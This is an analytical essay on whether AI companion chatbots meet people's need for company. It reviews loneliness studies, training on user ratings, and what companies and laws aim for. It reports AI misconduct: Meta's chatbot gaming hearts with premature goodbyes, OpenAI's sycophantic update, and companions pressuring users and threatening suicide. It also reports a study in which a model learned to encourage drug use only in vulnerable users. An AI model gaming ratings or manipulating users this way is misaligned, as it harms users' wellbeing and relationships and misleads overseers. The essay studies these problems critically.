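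### Time with other people

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether time with an AI companion displaces time with people. In the second survey, they asked participants how much time per day they had spent with other people in person over the past week. Participants whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying these two estimates gives an indirect effect of chatbot use on wellbeing, through time with people, of about −0.02.

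That is very little, no more than about 0.04 of a point on the study's seven-point wellbeing scale. An average can hide large losses for a few people, but the study doesn't identify who they would be.

There is also a problem with calling it displacement, because displacement is a change and the researchers asked about time with people only once. Two users might each see friends for two hours a day at the second survey, though a year earlier one saw them for three hours and the other for one. The first may have lost an hour to his chatbot, while the second gained an hour, perhaps with his chatbot's encouragement. The researchers would record the same two hours for both.

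Because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same survey, the causation could also run in the other direction. Someone who is depressed may stop seeing people and then turn to a chatbot to fill the time. Someone whose friends have moved away may also turn to one without being depressed. In both cases, the person was already spending less time with people before using the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe their results as "consistent with" displacement, but the results are also consistent with these explanations.

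Even the measure of intensity only partly reflects time. It includes how many minutes a day people spent with chatbots, whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, and whether they were proud to tell people about them. A user who talks to a character for ten minutes a day could score highly if she is very fond of it.

The trials are better suited to detecting whether chatbots displace time with people, but so far they haven't tested for it in the right way. Fang and colleagues measured socialising at the start and the end but had no comparison group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano included one and found no significant effect on social health, but their scale measured how people felt about their social lives, not how many hours they spent with others. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot also wouldn't have taken much time away from other people.

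A chatbot could displace people without taking time away from them. Denise might talk to hers after ten at night, when nobody would have called anyway, and still lose touch with people because she no longer feels restless enough to arrange anything for Saturday. An hour-by-hour diary of her evenings would not show the displacement. The finding that people with Replika wanted company more deserves a follow-up, because a drop in that desire would have been an early sign of this kind of loss, before any friendship had lapsed.

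Displacement could also affect people who have never used a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from friends to an AI companion, the friends lose company too. If Denise stops ringing her sister on Sundays because she has already talked through her week with a chatbot, the sister may be the lonelier of the two, but a survey of chatbot users would not include her. A trial could also survey a few friends or relatives named by each participant.

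### What the questionnaires record

The table shows what each study measured. A dash means that the study had no main outcome of that kind.

| Study | Compared with | Feelings at the moment | General loneliness or wellbeing | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | Loneliness before and after | – | – |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Answering questions only | Loneliness before and after each chat | – | – |
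| Li and colleagues, two weeks | A fellow student, a journal | Daily mood | Loneliness at the start and on day 15 | Whether partners stayed in touch |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | Desire for company | Loneliness and social health | Participants' opinion of the effect on their relationships |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | – | Loneliness | Self-reported socialising |
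| Zhang and colleagues, about a year | Lighter users | – | Wellbeing, including loneliness | Time with people in person, at the second survey only |

In the table, the clearest benefits are for momentary feelings. The evidence on contact with other people is the weakest, partly because researchers have seldom measured it well. No study in the table compared people with and without a chatbot while tracking how much time they spent with others throughout the study.

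General loneliness is a more demanding measure than momentary loneliness, but it still measures a feeling. One statement on Guingrich and Graziano's scale is "I am no longer close to anyone". Denise might disagree with it because she feels close to her chatbot, while someone else in her position might agree because he doesn't think a program counts as anyone. They would get different scores even though their lives were the same.

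Even a lasting fall in general loneliness wouldn't satisfy someone who holds the relation view. The students in Li's study who used Sam reported feeling no less lonely, so on that evidence the chatbot also fell short on the experience view, where the standard is how people feel.

This may not apply to people with fewer chances to meet others. Elizabeth Dunn, Li's senior co-author, says in the UBC press release that students have many opportunities for company and that AI companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. A trial with housebound elderly people might find a larger benefit and a smaller drop in time with other people, because they have less company available to them in the first place. None of the trials in the table recruited people for being isolated.

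Measures of contact have the opposite weakness to measures of feeling, because they record time with people but not whether it makes someone feel connected. On Zhang's question about time with people, an hour beside a bored colleague counts the same as an hour with an old friend. Denise works from home, so an office job would greatly improve her score even if nobody there got to know her.

The students who stayed in touch with their human partner are better evidence of a new relationship, because their partners also chose to keep writing. Metko, summarising Li's study for the newsletter BrainPost, reports that students could keep using their chat rooms for a week after the trial. The share who kept writing to their human partner was more than double the share who kept writing to Sam. Some of those who kept writing to a person may only have been polite, and a week is short.

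## What happens when a system is trained on how connected people feel

The trials and surveys tested chatbots as they were at the time, but companies keep changing them, often based on how users react. If users react well to replies that make them feel understood, later versions will probably be better at producing that feeling, though they won't necessarily be better at meeting the need for connection.

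### How users' reactions shape a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts what text comes next. Its developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this means giving the model a prompt, rating its reply, and adjusting the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings can combine several things, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

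Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a model on what users liked. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could press on a reply and give it a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then went through four steps:

1. They collected a million examples of replies, together with the conversations that led up to them. A tenth of the replies had received a heart.
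2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a user was to give a particular reply a heart.
3. They had the chatbot write four replies to a prompt, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the best one more likely. They did this over roughly 10,000 rounds, while other reward models scored helpfulness and safety.
4. They gave some users the new versions and others the old one, and counted the hearts.

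Hearts rose by 9.7% in a version trained with a small weight on them, and by 28% in a version with three times that weight. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise was from 1,000 per million messages to about 1,280. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies stayed about the same length but were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

This can happen without anyone deciding that the chatbot should be affectionate, as long as users give hearts to affectionate replies. A company can get a similar result without a reward model by building several versions, letting some people try each, and keeping the one users like best.

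### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A heart is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the company cares about, such as whether users are satisfied. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, calls will get shorter, partly because some staff will hang up on difficult customers.

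At first, hearts were a fairly good measure. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts. Meta hadn't directly trained any of those versions to get hearts.

When Han and colleagues did train on hearts, the chatbot began saying goodbye too often. One retrained version answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Users tend to give a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version that gave hearts more weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

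AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues repeat a standard example, a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. They define *social* reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape what users want and perceive, in ways that put short-term rewards ahead of users' long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. This can happen without the system or the user intending it.

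Chatbots learn different ways to game different measures. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot end conversations early, whereas training on conversation length would presumably make a chatbot prolong them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study examined what the companions wrote but not how their makers trained them, so it can't show that ratings caused the behaviour. A company that profits from attachment could also design such behaviour on purpose.

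The best-known case of training on ratings going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and prolonged conversations too much, but OpenAI released it anyway.

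Users complained at once about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Oddly, users liked HH in testing but complained about it after release. Perhaps flattering replies are pleasant at first but become irritating with repetition, or perhaps the people who complained weren't typical. In either case, the tests were designed to measure whether the people trying HH liked it and came back, and they measured that correctly.

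### Two designs and one score

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when a company selects for felt connection and its chatbot also affects how often users see other people. Suppose a person's felt connection, F, is the sum of what comes from people, P, and what comes from the simulation, S:

F = P + S

Suppose also that each evening per week that a user spends with other people adds one point to P, and that a company has two chatbot designs. Fireside is warm, remembers everything and is always ready to talk for another hour. Signpost is pleasant but less absorbing, and often asks whether the user has rung her sister or replied to the choir. The table shows a typical user before she has a chatbot and after a month with each design.

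| | Evenings a week with people | From people (P) | From simulation (S) | Felt connection (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fireside | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Signpost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the company asks users how connected they feel and keeps the design with the higher score, it keeps Fireside, which scores 7 to Signpost's 6. Fireside's users see other people a third as often as Signpost's users do, but although they get two fewer points from people, they get three more from simulation.

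The company then tests new versions of Fireside. One of them adds two more points from simulation but leads users to give up their last remaining evening with other people. It scores 8, so the company keeps that one too. A point counts the same wherever it comes from, so the company can keep improving its score while its users lose touch with everyone they know. Selecting for F doesn't favour isolation in itself, since a version that was just as warm but made people more sociable would have scored higher still.

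Hearts are a worse guide than F because users give them moments after reading a reply. A choir rehearsal on Thursday can't affect a heart given on Tuesday, so reactions to single replies mostly measure S, where Fireside leads by 6 to 3. Suppose that after a year Signpost's users have made friends and spend five evenings a week with people. Their felt connection is now 8, while users of the original Fireside are still at 7. A company that compared felt connection after a year would keep Signpost, but one that relied on hearts would have dropped it long before then.

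No study has shown that warm chatbots reduce human contact as much as Fireside does, and the evidence that they reduce it at all is weak. There is better evidence that the same reply can please a user and make her less willing to mend things with someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered and agreed with them, more than one that didn't, and rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) adds that when people discussed a conflict with someone, the sycophantic chatbot made them more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

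If Denise tells her chatbot about a row with her sister, the reply she rates most highly may be the one that makes her less likely to ring her sister. She might feel less willing to make up and still ring once she had calmed down, but her rating would already be in the training data.

Ratings from real conversations suggest a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

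Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. Others sent messages it had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears can't reflect that later regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might instead reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. The ratings would then accurately reflect what users want, though not necessarily what is good for them.

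### What counts as gaming

A system games a proxy when it raises the proxy without raising what it stands for. So we can't tell whether Fireside games felt connection until we know what felt connection is supposed to be a proxy for.

On the experience view, the feeling of connection is itself what people need. Fireside's users have more of it after a month, so the company chose correctly unless the feeling suffers later, for instance because Signpost's users would have reached 8 by the end of the year. Someone who holds this view can still object to a chatbot that collects hearts without making anyone feel better, such as one that says goodbye to people who have just said hello.

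On the relation view, felt connection is a proxy for having someone who cares, and nothing in the S column counts towards that. We can't tell from the number of evenings whether a user has someone who cares, either. A user who goes from two evenings a week to one may keep the same friends and see them less, or she may lose the only person who would have worried about her. Fireside's users might therefore still have what they need, but their score of 7 isn't evidence that they do.

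On the function view, Fireside is better if the harm comes from the stress of loneliness, and Signpost is better if it comes from having nobody around. On the partial view, the answer differs from one part of company to another. A user who feels more comforted by a companion really is more comforted, but if it claims to need her care, as some did in Chen and Hiniker's study, she may feel needed when she isn't.

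When critics say that chatbots "hack" our social instincts, as they sometimes do, they assume that the connection chatbots offer is inadequate, so the accusation can't show that it is. Whether a school that drills its pupils in exam tricks is gaming the exam depends on whether its job is to educate them or to get them certificates. A cleaning robot that breaks vases to have more to clean up is plainly cheating, because everyone agrees that its job is to keep the room clean. There is no such agreement about what people need from company, so critics have to show that people need more than the feeling of connection before they can call raising that feeling a trick.

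Kirk and colleagues seem to recognise this. They say the core of social reward hacking is the failure to specify properly what an AI system should aim for in a person's psychology. Their definition mentions long-term psychological wellbeing, which a hedonist can understand as feeling good for many years. If Fireside's users stayed happily at 7 for the rest of their lives, and no alternative would have made them happier, a hedonist could accept the definition and deny that any hacking had occurred.

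The same point counts against companies that cite high ratings. These are evidence that a chatbot meets people's need for companionship only if there is some reason to think people need what the ratings measure. Training a chatbot on how connected people feel also makes that feeling weaker evidence that anyone cares about them, much as Denise learns less from her neighbours' thoughtful messages once everyone has an AI write them.

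### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Even someone who cares only about feelings needs to know whether the chatbots people like at first still make them feel good later. The best evidence comes from the trial that Kirk and colleagues ran after their survey of 2,028 UK adults. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity, to change how Meta's Llama 3.1 behaved. Adding the vector increased what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, so the model joked more, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The model became cold and formal when they subtracted it.

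The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned about half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and the rest to discuss UK policy. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

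| Outcome | Average lead of the warmer versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell with all versions, faster with warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose with all versions, faster with warmer ones |
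| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | Measured only at the start and end |

"Engaging" here means how people rated the chatbot on a scale from boring to engaging, not how long they used it. Over time, people liked the warmer versions less than they had at first, and the colder ones more. A company that judged by the first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would prefer a warm chatbot a month later. But waiting the month wouldn't have changed its choice, because people still rated the warmer versions four points higher. If both trends had continued at the same rate, that difference would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too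 soon to find out.

Ratings peaked at a strength of +0.5, below that of the warmest version, and so did attachment to the chatbot. This suggests that selection by ratings would favour the chatbot people become most attached to rather than the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about +0.28, still below the peak of +0.5.

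The emotional health results are a problem for the experience view. People with the warmer versions felt considerably better understood, but their emotional health at the end of the month was about the same as everyone else's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial probably didn't miss a large effect. The emotional health score was based mostly on questions about wellbeing, anxiety and depression, which largely concern how people feel. If feeling understood by a chatbot doesn't change a person's other feelings, it is a poor proxy for how well they are doing, even for someone who thinks that only feelings matter.

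The one benefit of the warmer versions was that they put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This effect shrank over the month, as did their lead in engagement. A hedonist can count the better mood as a small gain, and the trial gives no reason to think that the warmer versions made people's lives feel worse overall.

The growing sadness at parting is harder to interpret. People are often sad when a good friend goes home, and we don't usually conclude that the visit harmed them. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Kirk and colleagues accept that in a good human relationship excitement fades while attachment grows. But they are concerned that participants became sadder to leave the chatbot while feeling less and less understood by it.

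The trial has important limits:

- Everyone in it talked to an AI, so it compares styles of chatbot and can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none.
- Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had a single session and then no more for a month. They didn't assign people at random to one session or four weeks, so differences between these groups may have other causes.
- The social health score combined loneliness with social connectedness. If a warm chatbot made people less lonely and also reduced their contact with others, as Fireside does compared with having no chatbot, the two changes could partly cancel out.
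- The researchers set the warmth themselves. The trial shows how people respond to a style that ratings favour, but not what happens when a company trains on ratings for many rounds.

### Users who differ from the average

Averages can also hide people who respond badly. In the trial, 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a sign of dependence, and estimate that for every 23 people who get a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will show this pattern. They counted any rise or fall, however slight, so the 23% includes some people whose feelings hardly changed.

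A chatbot trained on ratings could learn to behave differently with some users than with others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, these users asked a chatbot therapist about things like their temptation to use drugs. Some rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them to give in, and others when it gave good advice.

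Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable users easy to recognise by including background information that implied each one was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such a description, though someone who tells the chatbot every night that she has nobody else to talk to is giving it similar information.

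Suppose a company has 1,000 users (the numbers are again invented), and 20 of them are isolated people who give hearts when the chatbot keeps them company but not when it suggests going out. Training could produce a chatbot that behaves like Signpost with the other 980 and like Fireside with these 20. If each of the 980 gains an evening a week with other people and each of the 20 loses the only one they had, the average rises by 0.96 evenings a week, and the company could truthfully announce that its chatbot brings people together.

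## What an AI system could be asked to promote instead

A company that tracks evenings with other people instead of hearts can still fail its loneliest users, but the better measure does change which users lose out and how. A developer could choose among at least five targets, and the four views of the need for company favour different ones.

| Target | Who would favour it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
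| Ratings in the moment | Someone who holds the experience view and cares only about tonight | Hearts, thumbs-up, "how connected do you feel now?" |
| Loneliness over months | The experience view, on which the feeling has to last | A standard questionnaire every few months |
| Amount of human contact | The function view, if isolation itself does the harm | Diaries, or questions about time with people |
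| The user's considered judgement | Anyone who thinks adults should decide this for themselves | Questions she answers after looking back over how she spent her time |
| Real opportunity for relationships | The relation and partial views, with reservations | Questions about whom she could ring, visit or join, and what prevents her |

### Feeling less lonely by wanting less

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect and to game, as Meta's overeager goodbyes showed. A loneliness score tracked over months is harder to game, because a reply that pleases Denise in the moment won't improve the score if she is lonely months later.

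But the score can also fall because a person wants less. Suppose Denise has one friend in town and wants five. She ends up one short if the chatbot helps her make three more, but also if it persuades her that friendships are overrated and she comes to want only two. Kirk and colleagues count it as reward hacking when an AI system nudges users towards preferences that are easier to fulfil, an idea they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

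On the experience view, Denise may be equally well off either way, provided her contentment lasts. Giving up a painful wish is sometimes sensible, for example when a man's brother will never speak to him again, but Denise could have had the friends she wanted.

If a company surveys only its current users, the average loneliness it measures also falls whenever its loneliest users delete the app, so it would have to keep surveying those who leave.

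### The contented shepherd and the abusive home

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their year-long survey that AI companions should support human relationships without displacing them. Making hours spent with other people a target could harm those who need less contact or a different kind, even though counting those hours seems a natural way to check whether AI companions are meeting that goal.

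Suppose the retired shepherd's sister gives him a chatbot trained to increase social contact. It recommends a lunch club and asks him every evening whether he has rung anyone. He joins the club to stop the questions, and his weekly contact rises from one hour to four, but he liked his life better before. The best reason to interfere is that he might lie undiscovered after a fall. The lunch club improves the chatbot's score far more than it reduces that risk, which a two-minute call each morning would deal with.

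Suppose a woman's husband reads her messages and has gradually cut her off from her friends. She spends every evening with him, so by this measure she is much better off than Denise. If she writes that she feels alone, a chatbot trained to increase contact might suggest planning a nice weekend with her husband. Suggesting that she ring her sister would be better, but it could put her in danger if he reads the conversation. She needs a safe way to reach other people, and her total hours of company might have to fall before her life improves.

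The developer could count only good contact, but someone would have to decide what makes contact good. If the woman rates it herself, she may call her husband loving, and the target would again be a measure of her feelings.

The same problem comes up with teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, says the model should encourage teenagers who may need support to connect with parents, caregivers, teachers, counselors "or other trusted people". If a girl's father hits her and the model doesn't recognize that he isn't a trusted person, it could harm her by encouraging her to confide in him.

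### The user's considered judgement

A developer could instead ask people what they think of their social lives. Someone might show Denise how she spent the past three months and ask whether that is how she wants to live. The best time to ask would be a Saturday morning rather than straight after a chat, and perhaps after a week without the chatbot. The shepherd would say he was happy as he was, so the chatbot would not try to change how he lives.

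Denise knows a lot about her life that no questionnaire covers, so her judgement is useful evidence under all four views, though none of them treats a person's judgement as what meets the need.

Its main weakness is that people adjust their judgements to what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences, and the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the judgement of the fox in the fable, who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who has been housebound for years may say she prefers her own company, partly because wanting more was painful.

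A chatbot could encourage this adjustment without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI can change both what a person wants and how she judges whether she is getting it. They also argue that a legitimate change of mind is hard to tell from undue influence. If Denise says after a year that she finds people tiring, we couldn't tell from her answer whether she has learned this about herself or is comparing everyone with a companion that never cancels.

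It would help to ask Denise at the start as well. If she wrote in January that she hoped to have two friends in town within a year, and in December she has none and says she is content, there is reason to ask more questions. It doesn't prove that the chatbot manipulated her, since people often change their minds for good reasons. Kirk and colleagues want tools to help users recognise patterns in these relationships that they wouldn't endorse if they noticed them. Such a tool could show Denise her January answer and let her decide what to make of it.

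### Stating the need as an opportunity

Philosophers who write about basic needs have mostly looked for goals for governments, but they faced a similar difficulty in saying what everyone needs without telling everyone how to live.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) that people have two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because without them nobody can take much part in any form of social life. They list "significant primary relationships" among the intermediate needs, which support health and autonomy in every culture. This is close to the function view, with loss of autonomy added to the harms. Like Max-Neef's satisfiers, it also allows for variety, since one society may provide close relationships mainly through marriage and another through large families. Taken strictly, though, it implies that a man with no close relationships is missing something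 even if he has turned down every offer of one.

Martha Nussbaum avoids this by stating the goal as a capability, meaning what a person is able to do or be. One of the ten central capabilities on her list is affiliation, which includes being able "to live with and toward others", to show concern for them, and to be treated as an equal. She thinks governments should secure the capability and let adults decide whether to use it. In her example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. The shepherd is like the person fasting, while Denise, who knows hardly anyone in her town, may be closer to the person starving.

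Nussbaum's capabilities also require more than permission. A man may be free to join any club but too anxious to speak when he gets there, or he may be good company but live where the last bus leaves at six. In both cases he lacks part of what he needs to make friends.

Kimberley Brownlee applies similar reasoning to social contact. In *A Human Right Against Social Deprivation* (2013), she defines social deprivation as a "persisting lack of minimally adequate opportunities for decent or supportive human contact". Prisoners in long-term solitary confinement are a clear example. Because the contact has to be decent or supportive, the woman with the controlling husband can be socially deprived although she is rarely alone. The contact also has to be human, so a chatbot is excluded by definition, however kind its replies are. Someone who thinks a chatbot could meet the need would want a separate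 argument for requiring human contact. Brownlee offers part of that argument in *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), where she argues that people also need chances to support others.

Researchers could measure opportunity by asking practical questions. Who could Denise call if she were ill tomorrow? Is there a group she could join this month, and could she afford it and get there? Does anyone rely on her for anything? They would need to ask the woman with the controlling husband, at a time when he can't see her answers, whether she can leave the house without his permission.

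A chatbot could still satisfy this target on paper. It might give Denise a list of forty local clubs, which would look like forty new opportunities but leave her as nervous as before about walking into a room of strangers. Or the opportunities could be real, but the chatbot so pleasant that she never took one. If the choir has a place for her every Thursday for ten years and she always stays in, she has the opportunity throughout, but on the relation view she goes ten years without what she needs. So opportunity is more convincing as an account of what governments and companies should provide for Denise than of what she needs.

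Opportunities also shrink when people don't use them. Suppose eight people in town would happily have Denise round for dinner, and half of those remaining lose interest each year that she doesn't reply. After three years, only one is left. She chose freely every evening, and none of those choices was obviously a mistake. A chatbot designed to preserve her opportunities would therefore have a reason to mention the invitations she was ignoring, while leaving the decision to her.

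No developer or government could guarantee anyone a friend, because other people must be free to turn that person down. At most, a developer or government can give a person a fair chance of meeting people who might like them.

### Does this avoid paternalism?

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. The opportunity target avoids this in the two cases that cause trouble for the contact target. The shepherd could see more of his sister and chooses not to, so the chatbot has no reason to push him. The woman with the controlling husband lacks safe opportunities, so helping her find some expands her choices instead of overriding them.

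A chatbot could still be paternalistic in how it protects opportunities. Telling Denise once that the choir has a place isn't paternalistic, but bringing it up every night after she has asked the chatbot to stop clearly is, even if the developer calls this keeping her options open.

Reminders she requested herself are harder to classify. Suppose she tells the chatbot on Sunday to nag her about choir on Thursday, because she knows she will be tired, but on Thursday she tells it to be quiet. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage change through evidence and sound argument if the user wants this, but she wanted it on Sunday and no longer does. It seems better to let her cancel, because missing one rehearsal does little damage, and a companion that kept nagging after she told it to stop would be unpleasant to live with. The chatbot could still ask her the following Sunday whether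 she wants to try again.

An adult may also understand that her friendships are lapsing and prefer the chatbot anyway. People knowingly give up opportunities when they enter a monastery or move somewhere remote, and few would stop them. A developer that cares about opportunity can make sure she knows what she is giving up, but making the chatbot worse company to get her to see other people would be paternalistic. Stating the need as an opportunity avoids forcing company on people, but doesn't settle how hard a developer may try to change their minds.

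The case for pushing people toward human relationships is stronger for children than for adults. Nussbaum accepts that for children the goal can be actual participation, not just the opportunity to participate, because they need practice now to have the capability later. A twelve-year-old who talks only to a chatbot may be losing the ability to choose human relationships at twenty.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

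The aims in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, come closest to promoting the user's considered judgement. Acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It considers fostering isolation corrosive and moralizing disrespectful.

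Anthropic also warns against training Claude on a rigid rule such as always recommending professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. A model trained that way might learn to put protecting itself ahead of caring about the person. So the company leaves much to Claude's judgement, and Claude has to estimate during a conversation what Denise would endorse if she thought about it. That is hard for anyone to do, and harder if the conversations have been changing her standards. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post about emotional uses of AI that Claude isn't designed for emotional support and connection, but many people still use general chatbots for company.

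OpenAI puts more emphasis on protecting relationships with people. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states that the company's models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The company is concerned about exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of users' relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone with plenty of friends who also enjoys talking to ChatGPT wouldn't be a concern. Under its rules, GPT-6 Astra shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users under 18, it also shouldn't engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

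OpenAI has also said it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" does not settle the main question, because the four views differ on how much Denise benefits from her pleasant hour each evening.

### What the companies' tests measure

The most detailed figures on emotional reliance come from OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company tested the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and a language model graded whether the replies broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of the August version's replies were acceptable, compared with 97.6% of the October version's.

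OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so an updated model would probably score better on it even if it had improved little overall. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, where it estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory replies of this kind by about 80%.

Clinicians also compared replies to challenging conversations about emotional reliance and found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics they reviewed, clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. The automated score of 97.6% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's policy, but not that experts would approve of nearly all its replies.

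OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and that it has to accept some false alarms.

In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the model tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to the good things people give her, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. That is a sensible reply, but Denise could read something like it every night for a year and still spend every evening alone. The model would pass the test each time, because the test measures what the model writes, not what happens to the user.

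Later results have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among users under 18, again on deliberately difficult cases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models against the company's whole rulebook for model behaviour. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test had only 596 short prompts for 225 areas of the rulebook, an average of fewer than three each, so the overall score is weak evidence about companionship.

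Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing reports tests of how Claude handles suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, but none of emotional reliance. In one sycophancy test, Anthropic had its late-2025 models take over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The company hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so many may have needed no correction. But it thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and found that Haiku's greater readiness to push back could feel excessive. If there is such a trade-off, making a chatbot better at comforting Denise may also make it less likely to tell her that she owes her sister an apology.

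### The laws in California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services followed in July. The table uses the draft of China's rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025, and the final rules may differ.

| Concern | California's SB 243 | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
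| Disclosure | Companies must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must always tell users they know to be minors | Companies must tell users prominently that they are dealing with AI |
| Dependence | Known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | All users get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and companies must watch for signs of dependence and make it easy to leave |
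| Crisis | Companies must have a published protocol for suicidal users that refers them to crisis services | A person must take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide, and the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Human company | No duty | Companies may not make replacing social interaction a design goal |

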